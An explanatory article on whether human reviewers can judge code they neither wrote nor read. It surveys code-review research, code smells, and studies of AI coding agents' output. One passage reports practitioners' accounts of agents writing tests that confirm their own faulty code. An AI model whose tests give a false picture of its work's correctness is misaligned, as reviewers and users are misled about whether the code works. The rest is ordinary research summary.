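# Can human reviewers judge the quality of code they have neither written nor read?

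## What is code review, and what makes code good?

In code review, someone other than the author of a proposed edit to a program examines the edit, usually before it is added. Programmers call the edit a change, a pull request or, at Meta, a diff. The codebase is the whole body of source code that the edit would join. Many software companies, perhaps most, review changes in some form, and Google requires review for almost every change, however small.

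Code review goes back to 1976, when Michael Fagan at IBM set out a formal procedure called code inspection, in which a group met to go through a program line by line. This was too expensive for most companies to use in everyday work. In the lighter modern form, one colleague reads the change at a convenient time and comments in a web tool. In both forms, reviewers could assume that a person had written and understood the code. AI systems now write a large and growing share of code, and the person who approves a change may have neither written it nor read all of it. What that person can still know about the code depends on what review involves and what makes code good.

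### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop charges €4.95 for delivery. Its managers decide to waive the charge on orders of €50 or more and pass the request to a programmer. She edits the code that adds up an order, working on her own copy of the codebase. She also writes tests, which are small programs that run the new code on known inputs and compare the result with the right answer. Her tests check that an order of €60 costs €60 and that an order of €20 costs €24.95.

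Then she submits the change. Google has published an account of how it handles this stage. The author uploads the altered lines with a written description, and automatic checks run before any colleague looks at them. The checks include tests and static analysis, which searches source code for mistakes without running it. If something fails, the author fixes it before the reviewer opens the change. The reviewer comments on particular lines ("what happens at exactly €50?"), and the author answers each comment by editing the code or defending it, until the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me".

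Code review is usually quick. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed the logs of about nine million reviewed changes at Google. Over 80% needed at most one round of resolving comments. The median change touched 24 lines, and the median number of reviewers was one. Median changes at other companies were larger, up to 263 lines at Lucent, the telecoms manufacturer. Google advises authors to keep changes under about 200 lines and lets reviewers refuse a change for being too big.

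A code change at Google needs three kinds of approval. A colleague vouches that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone the company has certified in the programming language agrees that the code follows house style. One person often gives all three approvals, and an author who owns the code and is certified needs only the colleague's. When different people give them, the owner can judge whether the change suits the project without studying each line. So partial reading was an accepted part of careful review well before AI wrote any code.

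After approval, the author merges the change into the codebase, and the company later releases the new version to its customers. If the release goes wrong, a programmer can roll the change back by submitting another that undoes it, and Google reviews rollbacks too.

### What the reviewer sees

GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, gathers the material for a review on one page. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the page shows the description and discussion of the change, its history, the changed lines, the results of automated tests, and any findings from automated scanning. A status line shows whether anything still blocks the merge.

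Most of the program is not on that page. The shop's reviewer sees the new rule about €50, but not whether another part of the shop calculates prices differently, or how the code behaves with real customers, discount codes and a slow payment service. He can open the other files or run the program, but that takes time, and he has to suspect something first. In 2012, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. One explained that judging even a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading much more code than the change contains. Reviewers also estimated that they went to the code's author in person for explanations in 20% to 40% of cases.

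Reviewers often asked for the reason behind a change, which the edited lines do not show. People at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that reviews go wrong when the reviewer cannot tell an urgent repair from an optional improvement.

A bug can go unnoticed even when it is close to the lines being changed. In a recent case, programmers reorganising the encryption code of TrueNAS, a data storage system, changed a file that already contained a bug. A mismatch between two types of data was silently wiping the stored encryption keys at every synchronisation. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* presents this as a success for the company's AI reviewer, a model that reads changes and comments on them. Anthropic sells that product and chose the example, but the bug was outside the lines that anyone had asked a reviewer to judge.

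### Correct behaviour and maintainability

Code can be good in two respects. It can behave correctly, which means doing what the people who asked for it need, on every input it will meet. A fault that makes it behave wrongly is a defect. And it can be maintainable, which means that other people can easily understand and alter it later. Tests bear directly on behaviour and hardly at all on maintainability. Here is one way to write the shop's new rule, with amounts in cents:

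```python
def checkout_total(order):
    t = 0
    for i in order.items:
        t = t + i.price * i.quantity
    if t >= 5000:
        return t
    return t + 495

def invoice_total(order):
    x = 0
    for i in order.items:
        x = x + i.price * i.quantity
    if x < 5000:
        x = x + 495
    return x
```

The first function produces the total on the checkout page and the second produces the total on the invoice. Both pass when tested with an order of €60 and an order of €20, and every customer pays the right amount.

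A year later, the shop raises the threshold to €60. A programmer who knows only the checkout page changes the first 5000 to 6000. The reviewer sees only that change, and the new number is correct. All four tests still pass, because neither test order lies between the old threshold and the new one. A customer with a €55 basket now sees €59.95 on the screen and €55 on the invoice. Poor maintainability has led to a defect, although no line the reviewer saw contained a mistake. If the original author had written the rule once, in a single function that both pages use, with names such as `FREE_SHIPPING_FROM` in place of bare numbers, customers would have noticed no difference at the first release, but the later edit would have been safe.

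Programmers call the visible signs of this kind of trouble code smells. Kent Beck coined the term while Martin Fowler was writing *Refactoring* (1999), a book about improving the design of working code without changing what it does. Fowler defines a smell as "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the system" (quoted in Bergmann, 2026, *Code smells, explained*). Code can have a smell and still work correctly. In a later edition of the book, Beck and Fowler name 24 smells. The shop's code has at least two, Duplicated Code and Mysterious Name (a reader can't tell what `t` and `x` mean). Some smells concern shape more than content. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Ask Steve* column describes a pay calculation that puts its four outcomes inside nested conditions. Four plain lines that each return one outcome give the same results and take a moment to read.

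Beck and Fowler don't say exactly when a smell calls for action, because in their experience "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition". Programmers disagree about particular cases. Many follow a rule of thumb that they can leave two copies of similar code alone and should write a shared function only at the third, so the shop's reviewer could have let the duplication pass. But the judgement depends on what the code is for. If a rule decides what customers pay, even two copies can cause the screen and the invoice to show different prices. A person who has not looked at the code cannot make this judgement.

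Review serves both kinds of quality and has other aims too. It is meant to find defects, keep the code consistent, teach programmers, spread knowledge of the codebase, and record one colleague's approval of another's work. People rank these aims differently. In the Microsoft survey, 44% of programmers put finding defects first and 39% put improving the code first, though the comments they wrote were more often about improvement. At Google, the early employee who introduced review told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make people write code that others could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary.

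### What coding agents alter

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model working in a loop. The model reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, looks at the results and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Given the shop's request in one sentence, an agent can edit the code, write the tests, run them and submit the change with a tidy description. The steps from request to release stay in the same order, but what the people at each step know changes.

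The closest thing to an author is now the prompter, the person who gave the agent its task. The prompter knows what the shop wanted, but may not know how the code achieves it or what the agent assumed while writing it. If a reviewer asks why a line is there, the prompter may never have seen that line.

The tests are also weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code wrote them too. Practitioners told Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, about agents that write tests confirming their own faulty code. Suppose the shop meant €50 after discount codes, but the agent took it to mean €50 before them. Its code and tests would share the misunderstanding, and every check would pass. A human author can make this mistake too, but has usually talked to the people who wanted the change.

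Coding agents sometimes write changes that nobody specifically requested. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's agent Claude Code, explained that a team can tell the agent to watch a channel for bug reports, prepare a fix for each one and notify the engineer who last worked on that code. In July 2026 this version of the agent was producing 65% of the changes that Anthropic's product engineers merged. The engineer first sees such a fix when reviewing it, after an AI reviewer has read it. For the less critical parts of the product, no person has to read it.

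Volume matters as well, because review by a single careful reader was workable when changes were small. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta showing that, over a year, lines of code per change rose by 106% and changes per developer by 51%, and that agents accounted for most of the growth.

Google had machine-written changes long before coding agents. An engineer would run a tool that made the same kind of edit in hundreds of places. Google asked the reviewers of each piece to look only for problems specific to their own code, because other people had already examined the process that generated the edits. A coding agent writes something new for every task, so no earlier approval covers that code.

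Monperrus concludes that a second agent should review most changes and that people should review only those that are high-risk, novel or legally regulated. He bases this on other researchers' results rather than an experiment of his own. Houck replies, in effect, that the conclusion would follow if review existed only to find defects, but that teams also used it to share knowledge and teach their junior members.

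### How much of the code the reviewer knows

"Reviewed" can therefore describe quite different states of knowledge, depending on whether the reviewer wrote the code and how much of it they read.

- The reviewer wrote the code. This is the shop's programmer rereading her own work before she submits it. She knows why each line is there and what she tried and dropped. It does not count as code review, since she cannot see her work with a stranger's eyes, but it is the natural baseline for how much a person can know about a piece of code.
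- The reviewer read the code without writing it. Her colleague is in this position. So is a prompter who goes through every line that the agent produced.
- The reviewer read part of it. A Google owner who checks only whether a change suits the project belongs here, and so does someone who studies the pricing function in a 900-line change and skims the rest.
- The reviewer saw only tests and a summary. This person knows that the checks passed and has a description, probably one that the agent wrote. About the duplicated pricing rule they know nothing, unless the summary happens to mention it.

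People who review AI-written changes are spread across the last three. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In it, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. Yet 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. The answers are self-reported, and the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI review. But respondents had little reason to understate how carefully they review, so the true share who read the code only partially may well be higher.

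A reviewer cannot safely assume that the person who submitted a change has read it. In a Linux Foundation report on open-source projects, 61% of respondents said they review code in detail before submitting it. TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time* reports that not all coders tell the next reader they used AI. The review tool records the same approval whether the reviewer read every line or none.

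## How much do reviewers find in code that someone else wrote?

Studies of code review usually measure the share of a program's defects that a reviewer reports. Nobody knows how many defects a real program contains, so researchers either plant defects before the review or wait to see how many more are found in testing and use. Most of this research predates coding agents, so people wrote the code under review.

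### Inspection by a team

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote in 1975. Groups of three to five people inspected the detailed design and later the code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing revealed another 8 per thousand and six months of use revealed none, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. For one piece of systems software, Fagan put the share at about two thirds.

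Later experiments seldom come near these figures. One reason is that Fagan added the results of the design and code inspections together. He noted that in the systems case each found less than two thirds of the errors on its own. He also counted only errors that surfaced, so a mistake that went unnoticed for six months in a rarely used part of the Aetna program would not lower the 82%. He warned that such results depend on many factors and do not represent every situation.

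A good inspection team had four members: the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator who ran the meeting and preferably came from an unrelated project. Everyone studied the material alone beforehand. In the meeting, one person, usually the programmer, paraphrased all of the logic piece by piece. When someone saw an error, the moderator wrote it down and the group moved on without trying to solve it. Fagan recommended covering about 125 lines an hour in private study and 150 in the meeting, and limiting sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. At those rates, a thousand lines take each of four people nearly 15 hours before anyone fixes anything.

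Some of the benefit of inspection came from its discipline. Fagan compared inspected code with code reviewed in a walk-through, a looser group reading that the author leads. The inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing.

Companies that moved to light review kept the second reader but dropped most other parts of Fagan's inspections. The median change at Google is 24 lines and has one reviewer. Fagan's four inspectors would each have spent about twenty minutes on it. Today's reviewers have no assigned role or set pace, and they don't have to explain the code aloud, which is hard to do after only skimming it.

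### What reviewers comment on

Light review has several goals, whereas Fagan's inspectors had only one in the meeting. Programmers at Microsoft most often put finding defects first, and Bacchelli and Bird compared that goal with what reviewers wrote. They drew 200 discussion threads at random from the company's review tool and sorted the 570 comments into nine categories. The largest category, with 165 comments (29%), was improvement of working code, which covered better practices, clearer code and removal of unused lines. Questions and answers about what the change meant came second. Defects came fourth, with 78 comments (14%). Of those, 65 pointed out mistakes in logic, mostly simple ones such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and five concerned security.

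These counts do not show what share of the defects reviewers found. The changes may have contained few defects, since authors usually test before they submit. Bacchelli and Bird considered that explanation but doubted it because of their interviews. Some programmers complained that colleagues commented on formatting because it was easy. Others admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs outside their own part of the codebase. The counts also leave out any single comment that the author addressed without replying, because the researchers used only threads with at least two comments.

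How much reviewers find seems to depend a good deal on how well they know the code. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other aim of review, and much more than improving the code. And 82% said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. Reviewers who don't know the code can still write useful comments, but these will mostly be about surface issues.

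### Larger changes

In 2017, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli ran an experiment, described in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, in which they knew how many defects the code contained. They gave 50 developers, nearly all professionals, three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. Participants saw 31 lines in the small change, which contained three defects, and 233 and 490 lines in the two large ones, which contained ten and nine. A few of the defects were in the original code. The researchers planted the others, which ranged from misspelled messages to a possible stall when parts of the program run at once. Participants had no time limit.

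On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. This comparison is loose because the defects differed, and Baum and colleagues say the shares depend heavily on which defects they planted. So they also put the same kind of mistake, a call that passes two values in the wrong order, into both a small and a large change. In the small change, a call to a function that moves a column passed the new position before the old one, and 38 of the 50 reviewers spotted the mistake. The 490-line change contained two such swaps, and only 19 of the same reviewers spotted one and 16 the other.

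A swap like this is hard to see because the line looks right. The reviewer has to remember the definition while reading the call, which may be in another file. Baum and colleagues call such a defect delocalised and suspected that people with more working memory would be better at finding it. Forty-five participants took a test in which they memorised letters while doing sums. Their scores had a modest association with finding delocalised defects (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and practically none with finding the others. Reviewing time had a stronger association, with about one more defect found for each extra quarter of an hour.

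Participants also tired or lost interest. They spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, and found fewer defects in the second. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether large changes overload reviewers or lead them to put in less effort than the task needs. If overload were the cause, larger changes should have hurt the performance of reviewers with low memory scores most, but the researchers found no reliable sign of that. The cause matters in practice because a company can ask reviewers for more effort but cannot increase their working memory.

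The reviewers did not know the codebase and could not question the author, which probably lowered their scores. But they knew they were there to find defects, and the code held many more than usual, which may have raised their scores. Of the 92 people who submitted at least the small review, only 50 finished all three. Those who dropped out had done worse on the small change, so an ordinary group might do worse on the large changes than these 50 did. Baum and colleagues asked only for correctness defects and did not count code smells, although they note, citing a 2009 study by Mäntylä and Lassenius, that reviewers normally look for maintainability problems as well.

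In a 2014 study of open-source projects, Rigby and colleagues saw that reviewers found more defects in larger changes. Baum and colleagues attribute this to larger changes containing more defects, even though reviewers find a smaller share of them. Records from real projects can therefore make large changes look well reviewed.

### Attempts to help the reviewer

If size is the problem, splitting the change might help. Di Biase and colleagues tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) with 28 professionals, doctoral students and master's students. The participants first got to know the code of a small Java game by adding three features to it. They then reviewed two unrelated changes, totalling about 100 lines in seven files. One gave an enemy a new behaviour, and the other reorganised code that all the enemies share. Half of the participants saw both changes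 in one pull request, and half saw them in separate pull requests.

The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 reviewers could have found 42 in total. The group that reviewed the change as a single pull request found 20, and the group that reviewed it split up found 17, a difference well within chance. Only one person across both groups found the third defect. Splitting the change reduced false alarms from six to one, and reviewers took about as long either way. In one false alarm, a reviewer wrongly objected that only one class used a certain method. Of the six false alarms in the unsplit group, three came from reviews that went straight from the purpose of the change to its correctness. Reviews that started with the purpose and looked at the surrounding code before judging correctness produced none.

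With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the false alarm counts, six against one, are small. The unsplit change was also fairly short. The experiment therefore doesn't show that splitting a 490-line change into five would be useless.

Baum and colleagues tried rearranging the parts of a change so that related pieces were next to each other. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with a good order and 7.0 with a poor one. But individuals varied so much that the gap could be chance, and the study had fewer than the 60 participants the researchers thought they needed.

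In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (2024), Yu, Cogo and colleagues gave reviewers background on the code without changing the code itself. Their tool, Gherald, shows risk scores based on a project's history. A change scores higher if its author has done little work on the project or on these files, and if earlier edits to the same files and functions often led to bugs. The scores do not point to particular lines. Each of 48 participants reviewed three small changes to Apache Commons Lang, a library of Java utilities. The defects were real ones that the project's developers had accepted into the code and later fixed.

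Reviewers who saw the scores found 30% of the known defects on average, and reviewers without them found 12%. Of the 26 people with the tool, 13 found at least one known defect, compared with 5 of the 22 without it. Reviewers with the tool were not faster by a statistically significant margin. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the sample was small. Yu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 106 participants. Ninety finished, and the researchers excluded 42 of them for reasons such as skipping tasks, not understanding the changes, or taking an implausibly short or long time.

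Participants found few defects overall, which is more striking than the gain. Each change altered at most 200 lines, and the researchers had picked ones that reviewers could follow without opening other files. Still, 30 of the 48 participants found none of the known defects. In a pilot, none of 20 computer science graduate students found the defects in the three hardest changes, which dealt with unusual ways of writing numbers. The scoring was strict, giving participants no credit for genuine defects that the project had never recorded. Even so, defects that a project's own developers missed seem much harder to find than ones researchers plant.

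### Flaws that reviewers miss until someone asks

What reviewers find also depends on what they have in mind. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Larissa Braz and her co-authors asked developers to review a change in which one method accepted input from outside users without checking it. One version was open to SQL injection, in which text that a user types becomes part of a database command, so a malicious user can type a command of their own. The other used a quantity without checking its limits, which might let a customer of the online shop order minus three shirts and lower the bill. The code the developers saw contained everything they needed to spot the flaw.

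*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that developers often missed a vulnerability in the code they reviewed. When the researchers told those developers that there was one and invited them to look again, a significant portion found it. Those reviewers evidently knew enough to recognise the flaw the first time but had not been looking for it.

A year later, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a request beforehand would have the same effect. Of its 150 participants, 71% reported at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect the vulnerability. If that figure compares probabilities, at most one in eight unprompted reviewers found it, but studies of this kind often report odds, in which case that limit does not apply. Adding a security checklist brought no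 significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change and the flaws it contained.

Fagan wrote that people have to learn, or receive prompts, to find errors effectively, and he gave his inspectors checklists of clues for each common type of error. Braz and colleagues confirm the value of prompts but not of checklists. Prompts are limited in daily work because whoever writes one has to guess what kind of flaw the change might contain, and nobody can ask a reviewer to concentrate on every kind.

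### Reviewed code in the field

Experiments measure what reviewers notice in an hour or so, while the evidence on whether review leads to better software comes from project records. In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues compared components of open-source systems by the share of their changes that had been reviewed. According to Bavota and Russo's summary in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, components with a higher share of reviewed changes were less likely to need repairs after release. Components whose reviews had drawn little participation needed more repairs.

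Bavota and Russo (2015) studied about 87,000 changes in three open-source projects. They counted a change as reviewed if the project's review tool listed at least one reviewer other than the author. To find the changes that had introduced bugs, they traced the lines altered by each bug fix back to the change that had last touched them. In LibreOffice, an office suite, they traced bug fixes to 6% of unreviewed changes and 3% of reviewed ones. The rate was also lower for reviewed changes in Android and in Scilab, a program for numerical computing, although the paper's Android figures are inconsistent with one another. Reviewed code also scored higher on an automatic measure of readability.

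The reviewers probably caught some of the bugs. Bavota and Russo checked whether size could instead explain the gap between reviewed and unreviewed changes, since larger changes are more likely to be blamed for a later repair. In LibreOffice and Scilab the reviewed changes were the larger ones, so size cannot explain the gap there.

Other explanations are possible because changes were not randomly assigned to review. In LibreOffice, only about one in ten was reviewed. Programmers who send their work for review may also test it more carefully, or the reviewed changes may be in parts of the program where few users would run into a bug. The tracing method is also rough. When Yu and colleagues used it on Apache Commons Lang, they started with 590 changes that seemed to have introduced bugs, and only 261 remained after they removed the doubtful cases.

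If reading prevents bugs, more reading should prevent more of them. The records support this only weakly. In LibreOffice, changes that caused no trouble had 1.28 reviewers on average, and changes that led to a repair had 1.08. Scilab showed a similar small difference and Android showed none. The number of comments made no clear difference in any of the three projects, but comment counts are hard to interpret because a long discussion can mean either a careful reviewer or a bad change.

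### How many defects remain

The share of defects found in these studies ranges from 12% for unaided reviewers in the Apache experiment to 82% for Fagan's inspectors. Much of this spread is due to the choice of defects and the number of readers. The figures from Baum and colleagues are probably the best guide to how much one person finds when carefully reading a colleague's code, because the same people reviewed a small change and two large ones.

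Fagan estimated how many errors remain from the share that a team's inspections usually find. If they usually find half and the latest one found ten, about ten remain. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who reports three defects in a 30-line change, and who finds 59% as these reviewers did, has probably missed two. A reviewer who reports three in a change of several hundred lines, and finds 35%, has probably missed five or six. Neither reviewer can tell from the three reported defects how many are left. At Meta, where the number of lines per change roughly doubled in a year, a reviewer who still reports as many defects per change as before is probably missing more of them.

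## Can a reviewer spot code smells in AI-written code?

Running a program can confirm a suspected defect but not a code smell, so someone has to look at the code. How well a reviewer can spot a smell depends mostly on whether the evidence is in the changed lines or in files that the review page does not show.

### How people and tools find smells

A reviewer who knows the programming language can spot local smells without knowing the project, because they are visible in the changed lines. For example, a function may run to 200 lines or nest its conditions five deep, or a comment may only repeat the code, such as "add one to count" above `count = count + 1`.

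People can find contextual smells only by comparing the change with the rest of the codebase. A new function may repeat one that already exists. A single decision may be coded in several files, as the shop's threshold for free delivery was. Fowler calls this Shotgun Surgery. Code may also be dead, meaning nothing uses it any more. If an agent writes a new function and makes every page call it, the old function stays in the codebase, and the reviewer doesn't see it because none of its lines have changed.

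| Smell | Where the evidence is | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Long function | Changed lines | Try to say in one sentence what it does |
| Deep nesting | Changed lines | Follow the indentation |
| Needless comments | Changed lines | Ask what a reader would lose without them |
| Duplicated logic | Other code | Search for code that already does the job |
| One decision in many files | Other code | Search for the value or rule being edited |
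| Dead code | Other code | Search for callers of whatever the change replaced |

The division is a little rough. If a change adds five lines to a function that already has 300, the reviewer may see only those five lines.

Static analysis tools find smells by measuring properties of each class, function and statement, such as its length or the number of separate paths through it. They warn about anything over a set limit, so the choice of limit matters a great deal. Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2019), in *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells*, began with limits from earlier research, but their detector flagged so many sound classes that they had to make the criteria for a warning stricter.

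### A tidy function that the shop already has

Suppose the online shop wants its checkout page to tell customers how much more they need to spend for free delivery. The coding agent has the amount in cents and needs to display it as a price. It adds this function to the checkout code:

```python
def format_price(amount_cents: int, show_currency: bool = True) -> str:
    """Return an amount in cents as a price that customers can read.

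    Examples: 495 becomes "€4.95" and 123456 becomes "€1,234.56".
    """
    is_negative = amount_cents < 0
    euros, cents = divmod(abs(amount_cents), 100)

    # Put a comma between each group of three digits.
    digits = str(euros)
    groups = []
    while len(digits) > 3:
        groups.insert(0, digits[-3:])
        digits = digits[:-3]
    groups.insert(0, digits)

    price = f"{','.join(groups)}.{cents:02d}"

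    if show_currency:
        price = f"€{price}"

    if is_negative:
        price = f"-{price}"

    return price
```

A reviewer who reads these 25 lines will find little to object to. The names are clear, the description gives examples, and the function handles refunds correctly. But the shop's invoice code has contained this for years:

```python
def eur(c):
    s = "-" if c < 0 else ""
    return f"{s}€{abs(c) / 100:,.2f}"
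```

Both functions produce the same text for any amount the shop will charge. The older one has a poor name, and a reviewer who saw the two side by side without knowing their history would probably prefer the newer one. As with the delivery threshold, the duplication causes trouble when someone edits the code later. If the shop switches to the German style, 1.234,56 €, a programmer who edits `eur` will change the format only on the invoices.

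Nothing in the new function points to `eur`. The reviewer has to suspect that a shop which prints invoices must already have some way of writing a price. After that, the search takes a minute or two. The command `git grep` lists every line in the codebase that matches a pattern:

```
git grep -n "€"
git grep -n -E "/ *100"
git grep -n -i -E "def .*(price|money|amount|eur)"
git grep -n "show_currency"
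```

The first command searches for the symbol that any such function has to print, and the second searches for the conversion from cents to euros. Either would find `eur`. The third searches for likely names and is less dependable, since it works only if the reviewer thinks of "eur". The last lists every use of the new function's option to leave out the euro sign. If nothing in the shop uses that option, the agent has also added code that nobody needs. A reviewer who can't think of a pattern can open a page that already displays prices and see which function it calls.

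The best repair is to give `eur` a better name and call it from both places, which turns the agent's 25 lines into one.

### How far people agree

People who look at the same code often disagree about whether it smells. Hozano, Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Are you smelling it?*, asked 75 developers to judge examples of 15 types of smell and collected more than 2,700 judgements. Agreement was low for all 15 types. Developers who used the same rules of thumb to identify a smell were more likely to agree, but background and experience had no consistent effect on agreement.

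*Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection* compared how people and tools judged two smells: God Class, where a class does far too many jobs, and Feature Envy, where a function works mostly with another class's data. The researchers measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They concluded that judging these smells is partly subjective, and suspected that lack of training also played a part.

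Knowledge of the system seems to matter more than general skill. *Understanding Code Smell Detection via Code Review* (2021) cites a survey by Palomba and colleagues in which experience and knowledge of the system were critical to identifying smells. It also cites a later replication in which developers considered smells critical in theory but less critical in practice.

Reviewers are probably less likely to disagree about whether logic is duplicated than about whether a class is a God Class. They can compare `format_price` and `eur` to establish whether the two functions do the same thing, though they may still disagree about whether to merge them. But they can only make that comparison if they find both functions.

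### What review does to smells

If reviewers noticed smells and asked authors to remove them, code should be cleaner after review than before. Pascarella and colleagues tested this on 21,879 reviews from seven open-source Java projects. They measured six types of smell in each file, both in the version the author first submitted and in the version reviewers approved. They defined severity as the measurement divided by its limit, so a class of 750 lines would score 1.5 if the limit were 500.

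About 70% of the reviewed files had at least one smell when they entered review. Review reduced the severity of at least one smell in only 4% of those files. Reductions were more common where reviewers had commented more, and less common where only the author had approved the change.

Pascarella and colleagues then read the discussions behind 365 of the reductions. Only 19 referred to the smell itself. In the other 95%, nobody had mentioned a smell or a design problem, and the improvement was a side effect of some other request, typically for a repair, a speed improvement or an extra feature. Some of the reductions barely improved the code. One of the six smells was Lazy Class, a class too small to justify its existence, and adding almost anything to such a class lowers its smell score. In one project a reviewer's request for more logging had that effect.

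These figures probably make reviewers look worse than they are. Many of the smells must have been in the files before the change, and a reviewer judging 20 new lines has good reason not to demand that the author rebuild the whole class. The method also misses smells that authors avoided because they knew a colleague would look. Reviewers may also have discussed design outside the review tool, although Pascarella and colleagues chose projects whose developers mostly worked remotely and used the tool heavily. Still, even where the code improved, reviewers had rarely discussed its design. The code in these projects was also written by people rather than AI.

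### Counting smells in AI-written code

The largest count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which covers 302,579 commits (saved sets of edits) from 6,299 public GitHub projects. Each commit was explicitly marked as written wholly or partly by one of five AI tools. The researchers ran static analysis on every altered file as it stood before and after the commit. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only afterwards and on an altered line.

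This gave 484,366 issues, of which 89% were code smells, 6% were likely defects and 5% were security risks. (An earlier version of the paper reported 484,606 issues in 304,362 commits.) Only 9% of the commits introduced issues, with an average of about 17 each. The most common issue was code that catches every possible error, often without doing anything about it. In one case, Claude Code wrote a step that loads saved data and silently continues if the loading fails. Unused variables were the second most common issue.

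Liu and colleagues also checked whether each issue was still in the project's latest version. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (23%) remained. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old, so those that survive the first few months may tend to stay. An issue counted as gone even if someone had deleted or rewritten the file for unrelated reasons.

Liu and colleagues found about half a million issues in AI-marked commits, but they did not compare these with human commits. Developers often use AI without leaving a mark, so the researchers could not be sure which commits were purely human. The AI-marked commits removed 439,817 smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, but they introduced more security risks and likely defects than they removed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported issues by hand and found that about 86% were real.

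Studies that compare AI-written code with human code mostly find little difference or a small advantage for the AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared changes by five coding agents with human changes from some of the same projects. Risky patterns, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. Changes by OpenAI's Codex also had fewer overlong lines and fewer leftover "to do" notes. The agents often differed more from one another than from people. Kraishan found signs that 6% of Codex's changes, 11.5% of human ones and 14.5% of those by the agent Devin were rolled back within 90 days of being merged. He looked for rollbacks of the file each change had altered most, so some may have undone a different edit. The data end in July 2025, which makes them old for this subject.

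A more recent paper, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), had a similar result for configuration files, which tell a cloud provider what computers, networks and permissions to set up. It paired 2,645 agent changes with human changes made to the same project at about the same time. The smells it counted concerned wasted resources and poor organisation, such as oversized machines or a whole system described in one file. Agents introduced a smell in 10.4% of cases and people in 10.3%. However, the two changes in most pairs were similar in size, while agents' changes in the full collection were about four times as large as people's. The study therefore doesn't show whether a typical agent change introduces more smells than a typical human one.

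Tests can have code smells too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that agent-assisted changes added fewer smells than human changes when they introduced new tests, but more when they modified old ones. Both results were only just statistically significant, and the paper found no reliable overall difference for individual tests.

Results also depend on the setting. In an older experiment, *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), Molison, Moraes and colleagues gave programming puzzles to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and ran the static analysis tool SonarQube on its answers and on human ones. The model's answers had fewer bugs and were estimated to need less repair work, although on the hardest puzzles they sometimes had structural problems that the human answers lacked. But a puzzle has no surrounding codebase, so its solution can't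 repeat a function from another file. Liu and Kraishan also measured mainly local smells, because their tools looked at altered files or added lines. None of these three studies would have counted `format_price` as a problem.

### Duplicated logic

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) did look for repeated functions. Copied code is easy to detect because the text matches, but they expected agents to rewrite existing logic in different code, as `format_price` does with `eur`, so they built a measure for that.

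Their method starts from the project as it was just before a change. A model trained on code turns each existing function into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. It does the same for each new function in the change, after another tool has removed functions that the author merely moved or renamed. The researchers then compare every new function with every existing one, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A change's score is the highest similarity that any of its new functions reaches:

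$$\text{score} = \max_{f \,\in\, \text{new}} \; \max_{g \,\in\, \text{existing}} \cos\big(v(f), v(g)\big)$$

Here *v(f)* is the vector for function *f*. Because the score is a maximum, one rewritten function is enough to give a change a high score, however original the rest is. The average score was 0.287 for agents' changes, nearly double the 0.153 for people's.

The score measures resemblance, so it does not show that agents duplicated 29% of their code, or that they duplicated twice as much as people. Two functions can resemble each other for good reasons, for instance because both send a request to the same service. Using the maximum also favours changes with few new functions, since a change with ten has ten chances of a close match. Averages this low suggest that many changes scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions. If so, part of the gap may reflect how often agents add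 functions. All 617 changes came from one project, crewAI, which Huang and colleagues chose because it was the most active in their data. Agents and people differed little on conventional measures of length and complexity.

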